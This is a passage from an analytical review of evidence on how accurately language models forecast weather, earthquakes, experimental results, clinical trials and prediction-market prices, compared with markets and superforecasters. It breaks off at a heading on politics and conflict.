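The market's error was about 10% lower than the best public forecast's, but only 3–4% lower than that of a weighted combination of all six public forecasts, so much of its advantage probably comes from combining them well. The advantage was largest where the weather was hardest to forecast, as in Chicago and New York, and disappeared in Miami. The National Blend also moved towards the market about four times as far as the market moved towards it. Traders may be watching live observations that reach the public forecast only later.

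Temperature is harder for a language model to predict than it looks, because even a model that finds the best public forecast and converts it perfectly into probabilities is less accurate than the market price.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026. The models could choose among markets on finance, politics, sport and other subjects, but weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their stake.

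The share of weather positions that made a profit ranged from 15.8% to 53.3%. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy because they ignore the price of each contract. Contracts bought at 10 cents make money overall if 20% of them win, while contracts bought at 90 cents lose money even if 80% win. The losses are better evidence, though they also include the gap between buying and selling prices, which is often 2 to 5 cents. Claude Opus 4.5 made a profit on 37.8% of its weather positions and on 8 of its 15 political ones, but with so few political positions and unknown prices, this doesn't show that it was better at politics.

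Correlated questions can also make trading results misleading. One of xAI's Grok models was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct weather and market predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related positions settled against it at once.

### Hurricanes and monthly records

Language models might still contribute by reading what meteorologists write. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) combined standard storm measurements with the text of the US National Hurricane Center's discussions. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the text cut the average error in forecasts of wind speed 24 hours ahead from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, about 10%. The text alone was about as informative as the measurements.

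This result shows that written analysis can contain information about a physical event that isn't in a standard set of numbers. It doesn't show that a language model can forecast hurricanes, because the text contains the judgement of human experts who had already seen the output of weather models. The experts also published the text at least three hours after the measurements, so some of the gain may come from more recent information.

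Questions about climate records depend more on keeping track of temperatures already recorded. Twenty days into a 30-day month, two thirds of the monthly average is already fixed. If the forecast for the other ten days is off by 1.5°C, the monthly average is off by only 0.5°C. A forecaster who finds the daily data can do well without any meteorological skill, while one who relies on news stories about a heatwave may do badly. The public tests seem to contain only a few scattered questions like this, such as the Metaculus question on where March 2026 would rank, and they can't show whether a low score on weather, like the one in FABench, reflects poor judgement or a failure to find the right data.

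### Earthquakes: when the long-run rate is nearly the best forecast

Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen in a region, but they have found no reliable warning sign that a particular one is coming. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each extra point of magnitude. If large earthquakes happen independently at a rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − e^(−r/52).

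Take the question "Will an earthquake of at least this magnitude strike anywhere in the world in the next week?" With round numbers, a forecaster who knows only the long-run rate can expect these scores:

| Magnitude | Earthquakes a year | Chance in one week | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 150 | 94% | 0.05 |
| 7 or more | 15 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 8 or more | 1.5 | 3% | 0.03 |

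The forecast in every row is the base rate, so the skill score is zero. But language models would look bad at predicting natural hazards if a test had many questions about magnitude 7 earthquakes, and very good if it had many about magnitude 8.

Aftershocks are the main exception. The standard statistical model, ETAS, adds a constant background rate to the extra earthquakes that earlier ones trigger. As *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) sets it out, the rate at time t is:

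- λ(t) = μ + the sum of k(m) × g(t − s) over all earlier earthquakes

Here μ is the background rate, k(m) increases with an earthquake's magnitude m, and g falls with the time since an earthquake at time s. Suppose a large earthquake sets off strong aftershocks at a rate of 1/t per day after t days. The expected number between day 1 and day 2 is ln 2, or 0.69, so the chance of at least one is 50%. Between day 10 and day 11, the chance is 9%. A language model that reads about yesterday's earthquake can therefore forecast much better than the long-run rate, provided it accounts for how quickly the aftershock rate falls.

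Even specialised systems struggle to improve on this approach. In *EPBench* (2025), about 90% of the alarms from ETAS were false. Neural networks raised far fewer false alarms, but they didn't achieve a high hit rate either. A model with accurate probabilities can still have a high false alarm rate. If it issues an alarm whenever it correctly estimates a 10% chance of an earthquake, 90% of its alarms will be false.

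Small choices in test design can also change the result. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that ETAS fell short on unusually high counts by a factor of 8.3 when the catalogue started at magnitude 4.5, and by 2.8 when it started at 3.0. No published test seems to have scored language models on earthquakes in a comparable way. Any advantage they have would probably be small, because news and background reading contain little information about when a fault will slip.

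### Predicting laboratory results

Experiments test judgement better than earthquakes do, because a forecaster who understands the mechanism can often work out the answer. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 language models and 171 neuroscientists on pairs of abstracts from 2023. In each pair, one abstract was real and the other had a changed result. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time and the experts 63.4% (guessing would get 50%). The experts who rated their own knowledge of an item highest reached only 66.2%.

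Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each text was to each model and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice, rather than asking the model for its opinion. A model might therefore choose correctly because a changed sentence fitted the rest of the abstract badly, even if it couldn't predict the result from the methods alone. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the result, so they were using the background and methods too. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a clumsy change is also easier to spot in context. Memorisation seems a less likely explanation, because the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a model trained from scratch without the test papers also beat the experts.

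The models' lead shrinks when forecasters have to produce a result themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, some of which required a number or a free-form answer. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% throughout. The experts would therefore have been more useful for deciding which experiments to skip.

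These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest test, by Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models get up to eight hours, a computer and web access, and have to rank experiments by their outcome. One task was to rank 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction, each with a different additive, by how much product they gave. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. For four experiments whose true order is A, B, C, D:

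- A, C, B, D scores 0.8
- B, C, A, D scores 0.4

The best of thirteen setups averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks, and the worst averaged 0.227. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which no model could have seen or found online, twelve of the thirteen did significantly better than random. This is good evidence that models can predict physical outcomes they have not memorised, though far from perfectly. Scores on the public tasks were low partly because Tu and colleagues avoided comparisons that follow a simple trend and used trial runs, mostly with GPT-6 Astra, to judge difficulty.

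GPT-6 Astra did no better at its highest effort setting than at its medium one, although it took nearly five times as long. The models' rankings also agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The models often assumed that more of some property always gives more of the outcome, or ran detailed simulations of a quantity that turned out not to matter. Claude models had also shared mistakes of this kind on Polymarket questions, most of which are about people, so these mistakes occur on both physical and social subjects.

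### Machine learning experiments and clinical trials

Machine learning experiments don't react to predictions, and language models are trained on a lot of text about machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how much 288 ideas would change the results on eight tasks. The best model's predictions explained half of the variation in these changes, and all five models underestimated large changes.

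Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict an experiment's result. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this limit by running 24 machine learning experiments nine times each with different random starting points. Even a forecaster who understood everything about the experiment would have an error of about 0.211 from chance alone, over a third of the 0.561 error from simply predicting the best score so far.

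*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) trained a small model on past training runs of language models to predict how other runs would turn out. It compared this model with standard curve-fitting methods and a rival model that had also learned from past runs. On one collection of runs, the small model's error was 0.123, against 0.216 for the best alternative. On another, its error was 0.247, worse than the best alternative's 0.185. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, its predictions were less accurate than assuming that the latest value would never change. Good results on one kind of physical or technical question therefore don't guarantee good results on a closely related one.

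Clinical trials look like physical experiments on the human body, but many questions about them depend on companies. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models which late-stage cancer trials would run to completion and which would stop early. The score is the chance that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of trials, one of each kind, so 0.5 means guessing:

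| Model | Main test | Trials decided after GPT-5.5's training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The scores may have fallen because the models had memorised the older outcomes, or because the newer trials were harder to predict. Claude's result suggests that difficulty is at least part of the explanation. Its training data ran until mid-2026, so it could have seen some of the newer outcomes, yet its score still fell. It scored 0.82 on 43 trials decided after its own cutoff, but only nine of those had stopped. An interim look at the medical results was the stated reason for just one of the nine. The others stopped because of funding, recruitment, drug supply or a decision by the sponsor. These questions would be classed as medicine in a table by subject, although most of the stoppages depended on what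 people decided.

Memory matters less in some medical tests. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), models without search tools picked out promising drug targets about equally well before and after their training cutoffs. The change was −0.007 on the same kind of scale (interval −0.035 to 0.021). *CT Open* (2026) reports that language models still struggle to predict clinical trial outcomes in a live contest that uses only trials with no public results at the time of the forecast.

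### Survey experiments: people who never see the forecast

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups of people different messages and compare their answers. The subjects are human, but nobody's forecast can influence them, and they don't respond to each other. Survey experiments are therefore a useful control for testing whether a language model's failure at politics comes from not understanding people. If models predict these experiments well, any failure at politics must have another cause, such as people's reactions to each other.

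*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), a working paper, tested GPT-4 on 70 US experiments. GPT-4 played the part of many different Americans and answered the survey after reading each message. The difference between its answers in two groups was its forecast of the message's effect. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters'. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

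The larger study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. The final version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports on 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

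Forecasts can correlate highly with the real effects and still be inaccurate. GPT-4 was good at judging which message would work best, but Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if the model had forecast no effect every time. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, so the two had different strengths.

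The newest models are better at predicting the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. The models had no search tools, and the results came out after the models' training cutoffs. This is a harder control than survey questions because many of these studies measure what people do, such as whether visitors to an online shop buy something.

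| Forecast | Mean squared error, 862 questions from 21 papers |
|---|---|
| No effect every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Effects are in standard deviations, so that outcomes as different as income and test scores can be compared. GPT-6 Astra's skill score is 0.39 when the benchmark is the average effect in the other papers. It rises to 0.55 after subtracting the noise in the studies' own results, on the smaller set of questions where that is possible. The models were also fairly well calibrated. They gave a range for each effect that should have contained the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. However, the benchmarks are simple, and Vivalt had no human forecasts of the same effects for comparison.

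### Memorised findings and missing results

In the newest tests on experiments, models' accuracy seems unlikely to come mainly from results in their training data. GPT-4's correlations stayed high on studies that nobody had published or posted by its training cutoff. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early in talks or abstracts. She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. This should have ended their accuracy if leaked results had produced it, but the models still beat the average-effect benchmark.

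Publication bias is harder to rule out. Researchers tend to publish experiments that worked, so a model that always predicts the treatment will work could look better than it is. Registered plans help, because researchers write them before they know the results. But Vivalt started with 14,103 questions drawn from such plans, and only 1,459 were included in the main analysis, mostly because the rest didn't match a usable result in the papers. If researchers left out disappointing outcomes, the remaining questions favour forecasts of a clear effect. Vivalt also found that studies with longer plans were easier to forecast, and her sample favours studies with detailed plans. Accuracy across all economics experiments is therefore probably lower than in her sample.

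### Attitudes, actions and averages

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models, including GPT-4o mini, simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' answers looked about as realistic as those from simple regressions fitted to real responses. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

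The errors were largest for actions. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in a message, the models' forecasts of beliefs generally moved the right way, but their forecasts of behaviour showed no consistent pattern. The models also linked actions too closely to beliefs, with a correlation of 0.39 among the simulated participants and 0.11 among the real ones. A forecaster with this bias would expect governments to carry out their threats and voters to punish leaders they say they dislike. The test doesn't contradict Vivalt's results for much stronger models, because the models in it were cheap and old and the regressions had real data. But it does show that a model that forecasts opinions well may still forecast behaviour badly.

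Models also seem to have more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Political events involve many interactions. For example, a threat may work on a government that faces an election but backfire on one that doesn't.

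The biggest difference between experiments and strategic questions may be the number of people involved. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of accepting an offer. If 1,000 people decide independently, the share who accept will nearly always be between 47% and 53%, so a forecast of 50% will be close. If the offer goes to one president instead, the forecaster knows just as much, but the best possible expected Brier score is 0.25. A ceasefire may likewise depend on two or three leaders, while an experiment averages over many people. A model could therefore predict experiments better than ceasefires even if it understood people equally well in both cases and nobody reacted to anyone else.

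Share prices avoid this problem because they involve large crowds who react to expectations, and experiments in which people talk before deciding avoid it too. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. In one of them, participants judged whether a damaging military incident was deliberate. Some decided alone, some discussed the case as equals, and some advised a leader who made the final choice. The simulated groups responded to the experimental changes in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons.

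Coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, and the experiments tested biases described in psychology textbooks, such as taking more risks to avoid a loss. In the original experiments, discussion hardly changed the size of these biases, so a model could correctly predict the direction of a group's bias just by predicting what individuals would do.

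## Can models predict prices better than the market does?

Prices are the clearest case of an outcome that reacts to expectations. Traders have already corrected the errors they could see, so a forecaster has to find one they missed to beat the market price. Most language models fail to beat it, even when they can see the price and could repeat it. But most people fail too, and the few forecasters that seem to have succeeded include both AI systems and superforecasters. Failing to beat the price is therefore poor evidence of a weakness specific to models.

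### What copying the price is worth

ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives entrants a recent price with each market question, so an entrant could just copy it. Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, worked out in August 2026 how well that would do:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
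| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models have no search tools. Without the market price, they did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they still scored almost three points lower than a forecaster who just copied it, so on average their adjustments made the forecasts worse. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price.

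Dominus also ran a significance test on each of the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test subtracts the market's squared error from the entrant's on every question, then redraws the questions at random 2,000 times to measure how much the average difference varies. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entrants were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

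Dominus's headline isn't quite right to describe this as losing to the price that entrants were shown. The price in the prompt dates from the day ForecastBench builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. The 527 tests use the price on the due date, which reflects the news since then. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entrant could therefore improve a little on the price in its prompt and still be among the 442.

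The rest of the method agrees with ForecastBench's own documents. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's error sets the difficulty of market questions and that the price in the prompt is typically ten days old. Slides by Karger and colleagues give the same ten-day gap and describe running models with and without the price. Subtracting the superforecasters' margin of 0.0173 from the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to 75.6 and matches the published index. The significance tests depend on Dominus's own calculations.

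Some models clearly copy the market prices they are given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and Bastani and colleagues found that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. One anonymous system among the top 30 entries in 2026 came within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. This result is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because about half of all market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Two forecasters who independently consider an event nearly impossible will often give almost the same number.

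### Two possible exceptions

Only two of the 527 entrants came close to a convincing win over the market:

| Entrant | Average lead in Brier score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

Both results would be significant in a single test, but Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is much stricter. For any result to pass among 527 tests, the lowest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.0001, or the two lowest both have to be below 0.0002, and so on. Both results would still fail if the correction counted only the 90 entrants that were not clearly worse than the market. The lowest p-value would then have to be below 0.0006.

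Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out three weeks before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human comparison in 2024, before there were any scores. It is much less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system in July for already scoring so well on market questions, and most of those questions must also be in the August analysis. Skipping the correction treats Cassi's system as if it had been the only one tested, when it was picked from a large field for its high score, and this makes it easier to mistake luck for skill.

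The human result also has weaknesses. It comes from 39 superforecasters answering 57 questions on one day in July 2024, and a few surprises that each affected several questions could have produced much of the lead. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, as some of their written explanations show, so their lead measures what they added to the market.

### Forecasting with and without the price

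In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater both with and without access to the market price. When the system can't see the price, it can't be copying it. Ten copies of a model research a question independently. A supervising model then looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to settle them. Because language models tend to hedge, a final step moves the forecast away from 50%, so an initial forecast of 80% becomes about 92%.

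The system answered 76 ForecastBench market questions from the superforecasters' 2024 round, with the main prediction-market websites blocked. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better):

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model's forecasts were less accurate than the market price it had been shown, as was true of ForecastBench's own models. With search, its forecasts were more accurate than the price even when it hadn't seen the price, and they improved further when it had. This was a backtest, so leaked outcomes could explain some of the success. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff. On the wider set of ForecastBench questions, the score changed by less than 1% when they replaced the forecast with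 50% wherever their checks raised several warnings.

The same system was less accurate than the market price in busier markets. Alur and colleagues collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. They asked for forecasts on five dates while each market was open, which gave 1,610 questions but far fewer independent ones. The price scored 0.1106 and the system 0.1258. A mixture of the two with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system had some information that the price did not reflect.

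Under the formula for combining forecasts, a best weight of 0.33 and a gap of 0.0152 between the two scores imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. The difference would have been much smaller if the system had nearly copied the price.

In August 2025, Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live markets, where no outcome could leak. On the 64 markets that had closed by the end of the month, the system scored 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111 (lower is better), but that is too few questions to show which was more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, much worse than always answering 50%.

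### Early prices and late prices

Models do best against young markets. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models about 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search for news published before each date, but they didn't see the price. The table gives skill scores with the market price as the reference, so a positive number means that the model was more accurate than the market:

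| Share of the market's life gone | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| 25% | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −0.34 |
| 75% | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| 99% | −0.83 | −0.96 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after trading opened, but none did just before it closed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the same pattern on Prophet Arena, another benchmark built on prediction markets. Some models there beat the market well before the deadline, but prices then reflected breaking news sooner than the models' forecasts did.

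An early price may come from a handful of trades, while a late one combines the research of many people. The scoring also exaggerates the decline. Suppose a price correctly puts an event at 97% and a model gives it 80%. The expected Brier scores are 0.029 and 0.058, so the model's skill score is about −1, even though it also rated the event as likely. In *TimeSeek*, all ten models had strongly negative skill scores when the price was above 90% or below 10%. When the price was between 40% and 60%, seven of the ten beat the market.

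Claude's largest disagreements with the market had a similar pattern. When its forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 points, Claude was right 81% of the time if the price was near 50%, but only 20% of the time if the price was near 0% or 100%.

Leaks could produce the same pattern, since a leaked outcome helps most when the price is uncertain. But GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 at the first date without search, higher than it did with search, so leaky search results can't be the whole explanation. Bigger concerns are that half of the markets had less than about $35,000 in trades and that Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their results suggest that models can beat thinly traded markets, which fits the finding that models correct prices less in busier ones.

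### Three newer models ahead of the price

The best evidence that models can beat real-money prices comes from Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*. They compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with Kalshi and Polymarket prices from the same moments. (Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.) Three models had a better Brier score than the price, with intervals that exclude zero:

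| Model | Lead over the price in Brier score | 95% interval | Simulated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | 0.0014 to 0.0136 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | 0.0008 to 0.0073 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | 0.0003 to 0.0067 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.0059 | −0.0129 to 0.0009 | +16.8% |

The three leads are small, and their intervals correspond to p-values of roughly 0.01 to 0.05. With 18 models, the correction that Dominus used would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.003, so none of the three would pass. Yet if all 18 models were as accurate as the price and made independent mistakes, three or more such results would occur only about 1% of the time. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance is higher. The leads are therefore suggestive, and they are consistent with FABench, where leading models from 2026 did about as well as Polymarket.

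### Why profit is a different test

The bottom row of that table shows that GPT-5.5 made money in the simulation even though it was less accurate than the price. Gu and colleagues explain why this can happen.

Suppose the price of a contract is g, a model's forecast is f, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The trader buys f − g contracts, or bets against the event if the number is negative. Each contract gains y − g, so the profit is (f − g)(y − g). Rearranging gives:

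- 2 × profit = (the price's squared error − the model's squared error) + (f − g)²

The last part is never negative, so a model's forecasts can make money without being more accurate than the price. Say the price is 50%, the model's forecast is 90%, and the true chance is 60%. The forecast is far too confident, so its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.33 against 0.25 for the price. But it is on the right side of the price, so trading on it means paying 50 cents for a contract that is worth 60 cents on average.

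Before trading costs, a model makes money with this rule exactly when mixing a little of its forecast into the price would make the price more accurate. Alur and colleagues' system met that condition in busy markets, even though its forecasts there were less accurate than the price. A trading profit is therefore evidence that a model's forecasts contain information that the price doesn't, but not that they are more accurate than the price.

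Gu and colleagues prove that, given enough liquidity, their betting rule turns any Brier score advantage over the market into an expected profit, and that essentially no other rule guarantees this. The Kelly criterion, a popular alternative, sizes bets as if the forecast were exactly right. It would have lost nearly the entire budget on the same Gemini forecasts that returned 38.9%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, give a more extreme example. They replayed 58 Polymarket bets with the same forecasts and prices but different rules for how much to stake:

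| Rule | Return |
|---|---|
| $10 on every bet | −10.7% |
| Larger stakes where the model disagreed more with the price | −55.5% |
| Drop doubtful bets, then use a quarter of the Kelly stake | +15.9% |

The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329 on resolved bets, so the model's largest disagreements with the market were often its worst mistakes. With so few bets, the positive return could easily be luck. Still, if the same forecasts can either lose more than half of the money or make a profit, returns are a very noisy measure of accuracy. The same problem affects the Kalshi experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which all six models lost money. According to *Beyond Forecasting*, those models often ignored the advice about risk in their prompts, so bad betting may explain part of their losses.

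### Who reports profits, and what is public?

Company founders report the largest profits. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI, from the start-up Preseen, had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, an average of nearly fivefold growth per month. The forecasting company FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Alexander, the blog's author, believes both claims but notes that the stock-market result could be luck.

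Neither account comes with a trading record that outsiders could check. The evidence on FutureSearch's website (2026) comes from forecasting tournaments. At the time of writing, its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament and ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. These results are good reasons to take the company's forecasts seriously, but they don't confirm a return on shares. Founders whose bots lost money also have less reason to talk about it at a conference, so the accounts given there may not be representative.

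Researchers do publish their trades, but they trade with very little money. Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It ended with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few lucky bets may account for most of the gain. *Beyond Forecasting* links to a public Polymarket account with a profit of $53.92 from 20 predictions. Orders this small hardly move the price, but an agent that trades thousands of dollars would get worse prices.

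Even if the founders' reports are accurate, they are consistent with the benchmarks, because a benchmark scores a model on every question, while a trader can scan hundreds of markets and bet only on the few where the price looks wrong. Alexander considers speed and diligence a large part of the explanation. A human trader might spend hours finding one mispriced contract and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

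The founder said he could not repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. This adaptation removes the evidence of a model's skill, because prices corrected by AI traders are partly AI forecasts, and the next model may fail to beat them even if it is better than the last.

### Interest rates at the Federal Reserve

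In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster with the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, using a backtest with controls to keep the outcomes from leaking to the AI. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market, but it wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. The newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

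Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, also says they have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time, and the Fed did cut rates. But if the market was at 92%, its Brier score on that question was only 0.0064, so even a perfect forecast could barely improve on it. The Fed also has just eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test covers about fourteen decisions, which is too few to show that superforecasters are better than either the AI or the market.

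The company's other example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung towards the view that the Fed would stop raising rates. By Good Judgment's account, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they turned out to be right. This is the kind of shared error that Soros thinks markets make. A model that starts from the market price will usually repeat such an error, and to beat the market it would need a reason to distrust that price. We can't tell from one case how often people manage this, or whether a model that did independent research would.

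### Shares compared with sport and weather

Traders on a weather contract react to each other, but they can't change the temperature, so someone who knows tomorrow's temperature gets paid even if every other trader disagrees. No fixed outcome settles a short-term share trade, so the profit depends on what others will pay for the share later. If models are particularly bad at anticipating people who react to expectations, their forecasts should trail the market's by more on financial contracts than on sport or weather contracts.

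*TimeSeek* has 30 markets in each of five categories. These are the skill scores against the price, averaged over all five dates:

| Category | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of ten models | Models ahead of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | +0.29 | −0.11 | 2 |
| Economic data | +0.16 | −0.16 | 3 |
| Science and technology | −0.15 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Politics | −0.38 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Financial markets | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0 |

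Nine of the ten models did worse on financial markets than on sport, as the hypothesis predicts. A simpler explanation than a failure to understand people is that the models lacked current prices. Many financial contracts depend on whether a price will end the day or month above a threshold, and the chance of that depends heavily on the price now. Traders see live prices, while a model with a news search often has old ones. Suppose a share index is at 6,000, typically moves by 1% a day, and has to close above 6,060 tomorrow. The chance is about 16%, but a model that relies on a news story with yesterday's value of 6,040 would calculate 37%.

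Weather markets show the same pattern. Kalshi traders forecast temperatures better than the best public forecast, and the six models that lost money on Kalshi had mostly bet on the weather. Models therefore have trouble beating the market where traders have fast, precise data, whether or not the event reacts to expectations.

Questions about whether a share will rise avoid the threshold problem, but they are close to a coin flip for everyone, so models had almost nothing to add on ForecastBench's share questions. But Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus finance tournament. Alexander takes this and the reported profits as a hint that bots may be slightly better than top humans in finance and slightly worse elsewhere. One tournament is weak evidence for that pattern, but if models were especially weak on reflexive questions, we would expect the opposite.

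### Weak models or a strong price?

Human forecasts on the same questions help to separate the two explanations, because losing to the price is a weakness of models only if skilled people can beat it. Alur and colleagues give scores for people, models and the price on the same 76 ForecastBench questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.074 |
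| Alur and colleagues' system | 0.075 |
| Market price | 0.097 |
| Public's median | 0.104 |
| o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 | 0.110 |

On these questions, the market price was more accurate than the median member of the public and an ordinary model, but less accurate than the superforecasters. Dominus's human result uses the same superforecaster round, so this doesn't independently confirm it. But the price's accuracy can't fully explain why ordinary models failed to match it, because the superforecasters saw the same price and improved on it.

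But not all language models share this weakness, since a system with good search came within 0.001 of the superforecasters. We also can't attribute it to reactions to expectations, because ForecastBench's market questions cover sports results and climate records as well as politics and economics, and none of these comparisons separates the questions by topic.

The accuracy of the price is a better explanation in busy markets. Alur and colleagues' system lost to the price in those markets, even though it had matched the superforecasters on the ForecastBench questions. The loss doesn't show that the system forecasts worse than people, because nobody has published superforecasts for those 322 markets, and superforecasters might have lost to the price too.

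## How well do models predict politics and armed conflict?

The best AI forecasters of 2026 are about as accurate as professional human forecasters on mixed question sets that include many political questions, but no public test shows clearly whether that holds for politics alone. In the largest test devoted to armed conflict, language models did worse than a simple statistical formula, though those models were old and had almost no information about the wars they were forecasting. Governments most need forecasters to predict changes when most months bring none, and this ability is also the hardest to measure.

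### Elections, death tolls and decisions by rivals

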